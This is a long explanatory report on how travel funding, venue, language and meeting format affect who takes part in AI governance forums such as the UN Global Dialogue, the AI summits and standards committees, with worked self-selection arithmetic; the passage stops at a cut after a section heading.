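# How travel funding, venue and format decide whose values enter AI governance

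## How can the practical arrangements of a meeting change whose values it records?

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards, international agreements and company policies that set how people may build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it takes shape in meetings and public consultations, where the date, the place or website, the working language, the registration form and who pays all affect who turns up. If the people who turn up want different things from the people who stay away, the meeting records values that the wider population does not share.

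The forums differ a good deal in what they can decide. International summits produce declarations. The series began in the United Kingdom in 2023 and went on to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Geneva will host the next one in June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and nearly every initiative in it is voluntary, according to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days. It is "not a negotiating forum", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and ends in a summary that two co-chairs write. Standards committees, where engineers and company experts do most of the work, write technical specifications that bind nobody until a law, a regulator or a buyer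 requires them. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen partly by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that these assemblies usually have tens or hundreds of members. The authority that convened the assembly normally decides what to do with the advice. When an AI developer consults the public, the company keeps the decision.

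Most of these forums cannot compel anyone. They mainly produce statements of what people want, which others then use. For example, the UN General Assembly has told the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to draw on the earlier summaries and seek "common understandings" among governments, as an input to a wider UN review of digital policy. A priority missing from the 2026 summary therefore starts that process at a disadvantage.

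### From invitation to influence

Amélia, an invented participant, runs a farmers' radio network in northern Mozambique. She thinks that rich countries worry about the dangers of tools her listeners have never had the chance to use, and she wants the next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to put access to AI first. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, took a similar view in a May 2026 policy brief, which treats access as the fundamental issue for fair global governance.

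Amélia has to hear of the meeting in time. In 2026 the portal for written submissions closed on 30 April, more than nine weeks before the Dialogue opened, so anyone who learned of the Dialogue from the July news coverage was too late to submit. She also has to be admitted. Governments take part through their missions to the UN, while other people register and, where the rules require it, obtain accreditation. People outside government could also offer to take an active role in the 2026 thematic discussions, but the United Nations wanted these offers to come from a "senior representative or equivalent". Amélia would qualify because she heads her network, but the colleague who talks to the farmers every morning might not.

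Amélia then needs money for a flight from Nampula to New York, a hotel and a week away from work. In the resolution that set up the Dialogue, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states in the UN General Assembly encouraged donors to support travel through voluntary contributions but set aside no budget for it. If Amélia finds a sponsor, she still needs a visa. The South Centre brief mentions visa problems among the drawbacks of Geneva and New York, the cities that take turns hosting the Dialogue. After the first Dialogue, five coalitions of civil society groups (non-governmental organisations, campaign groups and community bodies) asked the UN secretariat to help people get visas, especially those from the Global South, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026).

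A Portuguese speaker who reaches the meeting still has to follow the debate and phrase her objections in a second or third language, because Portuguese is not one of the UN's six official languages. The Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* says that Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the 2026 co-chairs, acknowledged that indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing from the first Dialogue, partly because of language barriers.

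Then Amélia has to get a turn to speak. If 3,000 people, roughly the number who came in 2026, shared two eight-hour days equally, each would have about 19 seconds. Parallel sessions add a little time, but most people at such a meeting will never speak, and the speakers' list matters more than the guest list. The coalitions' requests were modest. They asked organisers to tell speakers that they are on the list, announce format changes at least two weeks ahead, and give people who cannot attend or speak another way to contribute.

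Finally, a participant's point has to be included in the written summary. The co-chairs choose the main topics and draft this summary. In 2026 they had 1,532 written submissions and two days of speeches to consider, and their summary identified four areas of "emerging convergence". Drafters who compress that much material have wide discretion. The UN defends the arrangement by arguing that a summary, unlike a negotiated text, lets every country take part on an equal footing. This argument has some merit, since small delegations tend to fare badly in long negotiations over wording. But it also means that only the co-chairs can insist on a sentence. At a session in Geneva on the day after the Dialogue closed, participants asked how the organisers used their input, and several civil society organisations said that they had had no chance to engage. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue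 on AI Governance*, add that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not remove the hierarchies between them.

Amélia's journey illustrates four terms. *Attendance* is being present at a meeting or counting as a participant in a consultation. She attends the meeting once she has heard about it, been admitted, found the money and obtained a visa. A written submission would count as attendance at the consultation without her leaving Nampula. *Voice* is what she says or writes and how she votes during the process, which researchers can measure, for instance by speaking time. *Influence* is the difference she makes to the final text or decision, such as the difference between the co-chairs' actual summary and the one they would have written had she stayed at home. *Elicited values* are the priorities and judgements that the process records from its participants.

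Attendance, recorded voice, elicited values and influence do not always go together. A submission may sit in the UN's online archive, and so count among the elicited values, without having changed the summary. A delegate who says nothing in the sessions but gives a co-chair a good paragraph over lunch has influence and almost no recorded voice. Organisers often report attendance partly because it is the easiest of the four to count.

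Small disadvantages compound, because the chance of getting through all seven steps (hearing, admission, money, visa, language, floor, drafting) is the product of the chances at each one, given success at those before it. In an invented example, someone with a 95% chance at every step gets through all seven about 70% of the time, and someone with an 80% chance at every step does so about 21% of the time. The first person is more than three times as likely to have their values end up in the text, even though no single step looks like exclusion.

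*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a model of this multiplying kind for citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lottery, or sortition. In the model, each person invited tosses one coin for general willingness to volunteer and another for each trait, such as age or education, and volunteers only if every coin lands on heads. Fitted to Climate Assembly UK, a 110-member panel of 2020, the model estimated that the people invited had an average chance of volunteering of 2.9%, while the lowest chance among those who did volunteer was 0.78%.

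### The arithmetic of selection

This doesn't yet show that the recorded values misrepresent the population. A meeting can reflect the population well even if 99 in 100 people never take part, provided that who takes part is unrelated to what people think.

Let $v_i$ be the value that person $i$ holds, scored 1 if they put access to AI first and 0 if they do not, and let $p_i$ be the chance that they take part. People enter the room in proportion to $p_i$, so the average among participants is roughly the sum of all the $p_i v_i$ divided by the sum of all the $p_i$. Subtract the population average and rearrange, and what remains is

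$$\bar v_{\text{participants}} - \bar v_{\text{population}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, v)}{\bar p}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average chance of taking part. The covariance on top measures how far $p$ and $v$ move together. It is negative if people who put access first are less likely to come, positive if they are more likely to come, and zero if the two are unrelated. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, gives this formula for online surveys that anyone may answer. He notes that taking part in such a survey requires a person first to know that it exists and then to decide to fill it in, which are also the first hurdles of an open consultation. Self-selection is the tendency of people who choose to take part to differ from those who do not.

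Whether a filter such as travel cost distorts the views a meeting records therefore depends on the question, so no meeting is representative or unrepresentative in general. An expensive venue may shift the recorded views on access to AI, if the people who cannot afford the trip are those who lack access, without changing those on child safety.

In an invented example, two groups of 10,000 people live at different distances from a meeting. In the distant group, 70% of people put access first, compared with 30% in the nearby group, so 50% of the whole population does. The nearby group attends at four times the rate of the distant group.

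| Group | People | Put access first | Attendance rate | In the room | Of these, put access first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 10,000 | 70% | 1% | 100 | 70 |
| Nearby | 10,000 | 30% | 4% | 400 | 120 |
| Both | 20,000 | 50% | 2.5% | 500 | 190 (38%) |

The population is evenly split on whether to put access first, but a clear majority of attendees are against it, even though nobody in this example changed their mind or meant to keep anyone out. The formula gives the same result. Dividing the covariance, −0.003, by the average attendance rate, 0.025, gives −0.12, a loss of 12 percentage points.

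More participants would not necessarily help. If the organisers advertise harder and double attendance in the nearby group alone, total attendance rises from 500 to 900 and the share of participants who put access first falls to 34%. The National Academies in the United States warn of the same problem in surveys, where extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may even increase the bias of some estimates.

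When few people take part, there is also no useful limit on how far self-selection can distort the results. Bethlehem calculates the largest error that self-selection could cause at a given participation rate. For a survey that 70% of the sample answers, it is 0.65 standard deviations of whatever the survey measures. For a Dutch website that collected about 170,000 questionnaires in 2006, from an adult population of 12.8 million, it is 8.61 standard deviations. The actual error may be tiny, but a maximum that large gives no assurance that the results are accurate, even with 170,000 answers.

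Polls for the Dutch election of the same year could be checked against the result. Three polls used web panels and weighted the answers to correct for bias, but one still gave the Socialist Party 32 seats when it won 25. A face-to-face survey of 2,600 people, drawn at random from the population register, was within one seat of the result for every party. An open vote can be much less representative. More than 90,000 people voted online for the Dutch book of the year in 2005, and 72% of them chose a new translation of the Bible. It was not among the nominees, but Bible societies and Christian media had campaigned for it within the rules. These cases apply fairly directly to AI consultations that anyone can answer online, but less well to summits, where hosts issue invitations and governments pick their own delegates.

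### When quotas work

The usual remedy is stratification, in which the organisers set quotas so that the participants match the population on chosen traits such as age, education or opinion. In the invented example, they would reserve 100 seats for each group. If the people who fill those seats are typical of their groups, 70 from the distant group and 30 from the nearby group put access first, which brings the share of participants who do so back to 50%.

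The result depends on that condition. Suppose that in both groups the people who put access first attend at half the rate of everyone else, perhaps because those who lack good connections hear of fewer meetings. In the distant group, the ratio of people who put access first to those who do not falls from 7:3 to 3.5:3, so they make up 54% of attendees. In the nearby group, it falls from 3:7 to 1.5:7, or 18%. With 100 seats for each group, about 72 of the 200 attendees put access first, which is 36%. Both groups still match their census proportions, but this room is further from the population's view than the one in the table, which had no quotas.

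The quotas still helped. Had the organisers let people come at the original group rates of 1% and 4%, with the same reluctance inside each group, the figure would have been 25%, so the quotas recovered 11 of the 25 points lost. They removed the distortion between groups but not the distortion within them, and a table of attendance by group shows only the distortion between groups. Bethlehem gives the same condition for weighting survey answers afterwards, which works if participants and non-participants within each group do not differ on the question at issue. He adds that traits which sort people well enough for this are not often available.

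One solution is to set quotas on the opinion itself. *Alternates, Assemble!* gives the example of a 100-member panel for the US state of Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. The organisers must know how opinion divides in the population, which is easier for American party loyalty than for views on AI across 193 countries. Enough people with each opinion must also volunteer. Climate Assembly UK had only 4 volunteers who were "not at all concerned" about climate change, when a proportional panel would have seated 6 or 7. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) raises the same difficulty for organisers, asking whether the usual demographic and political traits can serve as proxies for a relevant trait that the quotas omit.

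Flanigan and colleagues propose a finer correction. They estimate each volunteer's chance of having volunteered, then pick panel members with a probability roughly inversely proportional to that chance, so volunteers of a type that rarely comes forward are more likely to be picked. This also protects combinations of traits, which ordinary quotas miss. A panel can have enough women and enough young people but hardly any young women. The correction depends on accurate estimates, however. If these are based on age, sex, education and region, and people who are alike in those respects differ in willingness according to their opinions, the panel will still over-represent the opinions of the more willing people in each group. No method can give more weight to people who had no chance of volunteering, such as those without an internet connection when the consultation is a web form.

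### How far the formula reaches

The same formula applies to speaking time. Replacing each person's chance of attending with the minutes they can expect to speak gives the gap between what the population thinks and what people say in an average minute of the debate. Even a meeting that fills its quotas perfectly can therefore favour the views of confident and fluent speakers once discussion starts.

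The formula covers influence less well, because a final text is rarely an average of the participants' views. Where a text needs consensus, one government can block a sentence everyone else wants, and a drafter can leave out a point that half the speakers made. The formula also treats values as fixed, but a citizens' assembly exists partly so that its members can change their minds. If they do, a difference between the assembly's final views and the public's may come from what the members learned as well as from who they were.

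To use the formula, somebody must first choose the population to compare the attendees with. India is one of the UN's 193 member states but has more than a sixth of the world's people, so a meeting that gives each country equal weight will badly underrepresent people in India. A standards committee may not want to mirror the public, since it needs people who can write a test procedure. The formula is still useful there if the committee is compared with everyone who has the necessary skill, including engineers whose employers will not pay for the trip.

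## Who reaches the meetings where AI rules are discussed?

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest invitation of any meeting on AI rules. All 193 member states may take part, as may companies, campaigners, academics and engineers. The General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025 to fulfil a promise governments had made a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology policy. The resolution's seven themes include safety, human rights, open-source software and capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to develop and regulate AI themselves. The Dialogue does not cover military uses.

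The invitation to the Dialogue is so broad that absences can't be explained by who was invited. This makes it a good place to look for the effects of money, distance and procedure.

Preparations for the 2026 meeting lasted eight months. Diplomats held informal consultations in New York. At the April session, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked for travel support for representatives of developing countries (*Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). Other people could join online and regional consultations or send a written submission. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) dates the co-chairs' letter asking for submissions to 18 March, six weeks before the portal closed.

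### How many people came to Geneva

Published figures for the meeting itself, on 6 and 7 July 2026, range from 2,200 people to more than 4,200. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, gave the highest figure when he told the closing ceremony that there had been more than 4,200 "registered participants", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The same number appears without the word "registered" in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, and in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation that helped pay for travel, puts the number at around 4,000 in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

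The United Nations now gives a lower figure of just over 3,000. The co-chairs also used it in their official summary, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The day after the Dialogue, at a meeting that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise, Tammsaar spoke of 2,200 participants.

| Source of the figure | People | Countries | Organisations |
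|---|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar, closing ceremony, 7 July | over 4,200 registered | nearly 170 | 1,800 |
| EEAS | over 4,200 | more than 170 | not given |
| FES | around 4,000 | more than 170 | not given |
| United Nations and co-chairs' summary | over 3,000 | 163 delegations | over 1,000 (non-government) |
| Tammsaar, 8 July | 2,200 | over 100 | 1,800 |

Only the closing-ceremony figure comes with a definition. Most likely, 4,200 people registered and about 3,000 came. EJIL: Talk! links its 4,200 to the UN's FAQ page, which now has the lower number, so the UN may have replaced a count of registrations with a count of arrivals. Tammsaar gave the same figure of 1,800 organisations on both days, so the 2,200 may be a slip for 4,200 by the speaker or the note-taker. It could also be a count of a smaller group, such as participants from outside government.

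If the most likely reading is right, more than a quarter of the people who registered never arrived. The number of countries hardly changes between the two counts, while the number of organisations falls from 1,800 to a little over 1,000. Some of that fall may come from different counting rules, since the larger figure could include ministries and UN agencies. But the fall suggests that most of the people who dropped out came from outside government. Refused visas and unsuccessful grant applications would produce this pattern, but so would people in Geneva registering in case they could attend and then not going. The UN could settle the matter by publishing both registrations and arrivals by country and type of organisation.

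### Who was missing

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table. All 193 were invited, but at least 30 sent no delegation.

According to the Global Network Initiative, co-chair Tammsaar acknowledged criticism on 8 July that the Dialogue could not accommodate every member state, and mentioned efforts to pay for those who could not travel. "Accommodate" probably covers speaking time as well as travel. In the closing session, his co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, limited the people reporting back from the thematic discussions to two minutes each, because some of the next speakers on the list had not been able to speak during the two days. Tammsaar then asked everyone to email their statements to the secretariat, whether or not they got to speak.

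The United States stayed away for a different reason. Aneja and Gupta describe its decision to remain outside or on the edge of the Dialogue as a political signal, which worries them because American policy often shapes what smaller and allied countries do. Travel funding cannot fix this kind of absence. American companies did attend. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a keynote speech in the final plenary and spent much of it on the gap between rich and poor countries. By Microsoft's count, 27% of working-age people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South.

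López conceded that whole groups were also missing, naming Indigenous Peoples, environmental groups and women's groups. In the Global Network Initiative's read-out, the five civil society coalitions agreed about women and Indigenous Peoples, and added that governments had few chances to talk directly with everyone else. Linda Bonyo, who founded the African organisation Lawyers Hub and co-chaired the discussion on human rights, told the closing session that no AI workers had spoken in it. AI workers label data and moderate content for AI companies, often in poorer countries. The head of UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, said that local governments were largely absent from global discussions of AI, although they already use it to make decisions about people's lives.

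At the session on 8 July, some participants described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". Others complained that there are now so many AI meetings, some held at the same time, that they cannot follow the ones that matter to them. A large ministry or company can assign a person to each process, but a small campaign group has to guess which one will count.

A subject can come up even when the groups most concerned with it are absent. Environmental groups were scarce in Geneva, and the five coalitions wanted the second Dialogue to name AI's environmental footprint explicitly. The UN Secretary-General still pressed for an environmental transparency initiative at the meeting, and Tammsaar called sustainability a governance question in the closing speech. But whoever raises a subject in a group's absence chooses how to frame it, and the framings can differ greatly. Smith presented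 the gap between North and South as a shortage of electricity, connections and skills, all of which his company would like to see more of. Aneja and Gupta criticise the Dialogue for assuming that more access to AI is good in itself, and for paying little attention to who profits from it. A farmers' organisation might have taken either view.

### Who pays for the journey

Bonyo told the closing session that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some people in the room had spent only €200. She gave no source, so the figures are best read as one well-placed participant's estimate. She also thought fewer civil society organisations had come because many had lost their funding, and she named two people who could not attend because they had been refused visas.

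The UN had no travel budget of its own for the Dialogue, so it issued a worldwide call for applicants and looked for donors. The ASEAN Foundation, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, the Heinrich Böll Foundation and the Slovak foreign ministry contributed money or help in kind. The UN publishes the donors' names, as the resolution requires, but its list doesn't include the sums or the number of people who travelled, so it doesn't show what share of the 3,000 came on a grant. Climate negotiations have a much longer record on whether such grants give poorer countries any influence.

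One of the grants, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship*, was open to people living in countries that receive development aid. They had to apply to both the UN and the foundation, with a CV and a statement of up to 300 words on the biggest challenge in AI governance. The foundation paid for flights, airport transfers and up to three nights in a hotel, and helped with registration and accreditation. Its offer did not list visa fees or lost earnings. Three nights were enough for the Dialogue, but not for the AI for Good summit, which ran in the same building until 10 July.

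The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, openly invited fellows in its call for applications to speak about subjects that matter to greens around the world, from labour and conflict to the environment, human rights and biased AI systems. A donor is entitled to such preferences, but they mean that travel funding filters who attends even as it helps people who would otherwise be shut out. In the previous section's formula, a grant raises the chance of attending for people whose values match the donor's, so it can reduce the gap between regions while opening another within them. Amélia, the invented radio organiser who wants access to AI put first, would be from the right kind of country for this fellowship, but might have found it easier to get funding from a donor whose main interest was rural internet.

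According to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue*, Thobekile Matimbe of Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation, told a consultation for the Dialogue in March that participation would stay limited unless civil society in the Global South had the resources to take part. Matimbe said civil society there also needed a role in setting the agenda.

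### Do the absent want something different?

A written submission costs far less than a flight, and the geographic mix of the submissions looks quite unlike that of most technology meetings. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other type of participant. This is an achievement, but Asia and Africa have more than three-quarters of the world's people, so they could still be under-represented.

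Governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency. The top priority overall therefore depends on how the submissions are weighted. Safety probably comes first if all 1,532 count equally, because civil society sent the most, but capacity-building comes first if only governments' submissions count.

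The areas of agreement in the co-chairs' summary are closer to the governments' order. As the United Nations lists them, there are four:

- AI's promise for development, provided that countries build capacity and do not merely gain access
- the divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children from harm
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a platform for it

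Safety in general, the top priority of most groups outside government, does not have its own item, although child protection covers part of it. The co-chairs had a defensible reason, since they were looking for convergence, and people who agree that a topic matters most can still disagree about what to do. Safety also had one of the four thematic discussions to itself. Still, anyone who wrote in to put safety first would struggle to find evidence in that list that their submission had influenced it.

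Governments differed most clearly on human rights. EJIL: Talk! compared delegations' statements in Geneva and found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China. Türkiye, Japan and a group of countries that promotes AI capacity-building did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all asked for AI grounded in international human rights law. The values recorded at a meeting would therefore depend on which of these delegations spoke.

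Uruguay's delegation used human rights language in its national statement but not in the joint statement that, according to the Group of 77's own text, it delivered for the group's more than 130 countries. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. This gives some support to the idea that rich countries care about rights and poor countries about development, but Uruguay's national statement does not fit that pattern.

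Counting words in short speeches is a crude way to find out what a government values. A bloc can only say what all its members will accept, so its silence on a subject may mean that a few of them objected. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that an alliance of 41 countries asked for AI governance "firmly anchored in international human rights law". The alliance includes Japan, as well as Kenya and Ghana, which also belong to the Group of 77.

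Values may differ as much within countries as between blocs. Paradigm Initiative, an African campaign group, wants the Dialogue to rest on human rights and not only on development and innovation. That position is closer to the EU's statement than to the statement from its own governments' bloc. So it matters which Africans attend, as well as how many. If visas and fares stop campaigners more often than diplomats, the people who attend will make the Global South look more united behind development than it is, and a count of delegations by country would not show this.

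The statements show that people with different chances of attending want different things, so unequal attendance could distort the outcome. This doesn't prove that fuller attendance would have changed the summary. The co-chairs had already received both positions in July, in speech and in writing, and they included human rights in their list.

### Regional meetings with a mandate

Before the Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended regional consultations, hybrid formats and explicit targets for balance, so that the meeting would reflect the people AI governs as well as those who build it. The organisers held regional consultations, which López thought were especially effective given the language barriers in Geneva. The five coalitions want these consultations to continue.

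Aneja and Gupta go further and propose a hub-and-spoke model, in which recurring regional meetings have the mandate and resources to shape the Dialogue's priorities over time. A regional body with a mandate would decide part of the agenda itself, whereas a central meeting can ignore the input from a one-off consultation. They also expect regional meetings to produce better evidence, because the meetings would take place closer to where people use AI systems and live with the results.

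Amélia would gain considerably from a meeting in southern or eastern Africa. Her flight would be shorter, and she might not need a visa. She could probably speak Portuguese, a working language of the African Union. She would also compete for speaking time with a few hundred people from her own continent instead of 3,000 from around the world. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative pointed to a precedent in Geneva, the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which has national and regional forums alongside its yearly global meeting.

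More meetings would require more diplomats and campaigners with time to attend, and participants in Geneva were already complaining about clashing events. Countries with the smallest missions would have the most trouble covering them. López herself has said that developing countries should not be overwhelmed by a fragmented landscape. Regional meetings would save effort only if they replaced some existing consultations.

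The other difficulty is giving regional meetings a "mandate". A meeting in Addis Ababa can agree that access comes first, but unless the co-chairs have to adopt that priority or explain why they did not, its conclusions carry no more weight than a written submission. Governments that like the present arrangement, where nothing is negotiated and the co-chairs write the final text, may not want regional texts that the co-chairs must take into account. The proposal would probably need a General Assembly decision. Without one, it could make attendance much cheaper but leave the distribution of influence unchanged.

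### Summits by invitation

The government hosting an AI summit decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The agenda has changed with the host, as the summits' official names suggest.

| Summit | Official name | Main emphasis | Who endorsed the main declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | dangers from the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU |
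| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU, at leaders' level |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | about 60 countries, without the US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | development, and wider access to computing power, data and models | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

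The British government kept the guest list for the AI summit at Bletchley Park short to make it easier to bring the United States, China and the leading AI companies together to discuss catastrophic risk. Only three of the 28 countries listed in the summit's declaration, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were African. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity. They argued that it had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most, and that its focus on distant dangers suited the invited companies.

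By contrast, France made India co-chair of its summit, brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and spread the agenda across five themes, so that safety was only a part of it. India hosted next, the first country from the Global South to do so, and focused on access and development. The number of countries endorsing the summit declaration more than tripled between Bletchley Park and New Delhi.

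We can't tell from the summit series whether a broader guest list produces a broader agenda, because the same host chose both. India would very likely have given priority to access even with only 28 countries attending, and Britain could have invited 90 and still made them talk about catastrophic risk. Who sets the agenda therefore seems at least as important here as who attends. The broader agenda also had a drawback for people whose main concern is safety, since their subject went from being the whole of the first summit to one theme among several.

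Including more governments did not settle the complaint that everyone else was left out. In *MAP-AI Oral Input into the Global Dialogue Stakeholder Consultation*, Hickock, Kakkar and colleagues told the UN that many global AI forums remain primarily multilateral, meaning that states run them and other people play a minor role. They saw the Dialogue as better placed to involve participants from around the world. The five coalitions asked for stronger links between the Dialogue and the summits, so that points made in one would reach the other.

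Switzerland, the next host, says it wants to avoid some of these problems in 2027. Rémy Friedmann of the Swiss foreign ministry told the 8 July session that the organisers would work through existing networks of experts and campaigners, strengthen the representation of the Global South and involve people from the start. Early involvement would matter because a host has usually fixed the themes by the time invitations go out.

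### Standards committees

Standards committees are slower and more obscure than summits, but their members can have far more effect on what companies do. The two that matter most for AI are the international ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and the European CEN-CENELEC JTC 21. The world's two main standards organisations set up SC 42 in 2017, and it wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems. JTC 21 dates from 2021 and writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

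The European committee's work has legal weight because of the "presumption of conformity". The AI Act requires, for example, that the makers of software for screening job applicants manage its risks and check their data for bias, but it leaves the technical detail to standards. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets those requirements, so most will prefer the standard.

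Engineers on the committee have to settle questions that are partly moral, such as which groups a company should compare when it tests for bias, and whether the standard should set a maximum acceptable difference between those groups or let each company choose its own. A trade union and a software firm could easily give different answers, even with equal technical skill.

Neither committee's meetings are open to everyone. SC 42's members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI and Germany's DIN, and each participating country has one vote. An expert usually joins a national committee, helps form its position and may then attend the international meetings as a delegate. JTC 21 works much the same way with the standards bodies of 34 European countries, but it gives larger countries more weight in the final vote. Mozambique has no route to a vote in JTC 21, although European rules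 influence products sold in Maputo. An American company can take part through its European subsidiary.

The fees depend on the country. BSI does not charge its committee members, while DIN and the American committee that feeds into SC 42 do. For most organisations, though, the fee is a small part of the total cost. ISO says that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Over that time, a campaign group that spent half a day a week on the work for 45 weeks a year, and sent someone to two week-long plenary meetings each year, would use nearly 100 working days and make six trips. At €2,500 each, Bonyo's figure for an African participant's journey to Geneva, the trips alone would cost €15,000. A company whose product has to meet the standard can treat the whole sum as a business expense, but the campaign group must find a donor willing to fund three years of comments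 on draft clauses.

The committee's membership is roughly what you would expect given these costs. In a January 2025 report on 143 members of JTC 21, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten for civil society organisations. The group has a point of view, its count is nearly two years old, and it counted people, while the votes belong to the national bodies. But much of the work, including writing the first draft, happens long before a vote, and voting rules don't remove the advantage of people who are paid for the time it takes.

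Companies employ most of the people who know how to build and test AI systems, so a company majority at a meeting is not by itself evidence of distortion. Attendees should be compared with everyone who has those skills, including academics, hospital engineers and trade union experts, but nobody has a register of such people, so the gap between the two groups is hard to measure.

To correct part of this imbalance, the European Commission already funds European organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, under a 2012 regulation on standardisation. They may take part in technical work but not vote. A funded expert can stay on a standards committee for the full three years and argue over a clause each time it comes back, whereas hundreds of outside organisations could send comments during the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose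 AI. SC 42 gives some outside organisations similar non-voting status as liaisons, but the international system has no equivalent public fund to pay for their time.

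## Does it matter where the meeting is held?

The next two large meetings on AI governance are the UN's Global Dialogue, which opens in New York on 3 May 2027, and the AI summit, which opens in Geneva on 21 June, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. For a policy researcher in Nairobi, New York is almost twice as far away as Geneva, but a diplomat at Kenya's mission in New York could take a taxi to the Dialogue. The two host countries also have different rules about whom they let in. Hotel prices affect who comes too, as do local laws, which may make a city unsafe for gay participants or outspoken campaigners.

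### What distance does to a delegation

Climate negotiations offer the best evidence on distance because the UN climate convention's yearly conference, known as the COP, changes location, so a government may be close to the venue one year and half a world away the next. In *Which Countries Send More Delegates to Climate Change Conferences?*, Kaya and Schofield (2020) counted each state's delegates at the COPs from 1995 to 2015 from the official participant lists, for 4,011 observations in total. They modelled the logarithm of delegation size, with a separate baseline for each country and each year, and controlled for income, population, democracy, emissions and many other traits. Each extra 1,000 miles between a country's capital and the venue was associated with a delegation about 3.1% smaller.

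The estimate is precise, but the effect is modest: a country 5,000 miles further away sends about 14% fewer people, or one fewer from a delegation of seven. Distance can't explain why Canada sent 287 delegates to Paris in 2015 while Eritrea and Trinidad and Tobago sent three each. A country's stake in the result matters far more. In the same model, belonging to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, is associated with as large an increase in delegation size as moving the venue 13,000 miles closer, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth.

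Delegations grow with national income per head up to about $2,100 a year among developing countries and about $10,000 among industrialised ones, then shrink. Kaya and Schofield conclude that travel funds should go to the poorest countries, and that organisers should choose venues within easy reach of small and poor ones. They also estimate that distance has a larger effect on delegations from developing countries (3.4% per 1,000 miles) than on those from industrialised countries (2.1%), though the difference could be due to chance.

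Some of the apparent effect of distance may come from hosting, since host governments tend to register very large delegations and the main model has no separate term for hosting. The study also covers only states, so it can't show whether distance affects campaign groups more than governments. It may well do so, because a ministry on a tight budget can send four people instead of five, but a campaign group with one AI specialist either sends that person or sends nobody.

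For governments at the UN Dialogue, distance from the capital probably matters less than it does at a COP, because almost every member state keeps a permanent mission in New York and most have one in Geneva. But a small mission may have only a handful of diplomats covering everything from peacekeeping to the UN budget, while the official who drafts the country's AI policy works in the capital. If the trip is too long for that official to make, one of those diplomats may speak for the country instead.

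New York is about 3,000 miles farther from Maputo than Geneva is. If the climate estimate for developing countries applied here, Mozambique would send about 10% fewer delegates to New York than to Geneva. Entry rules can have a much larger effect.

### How a visa application fails

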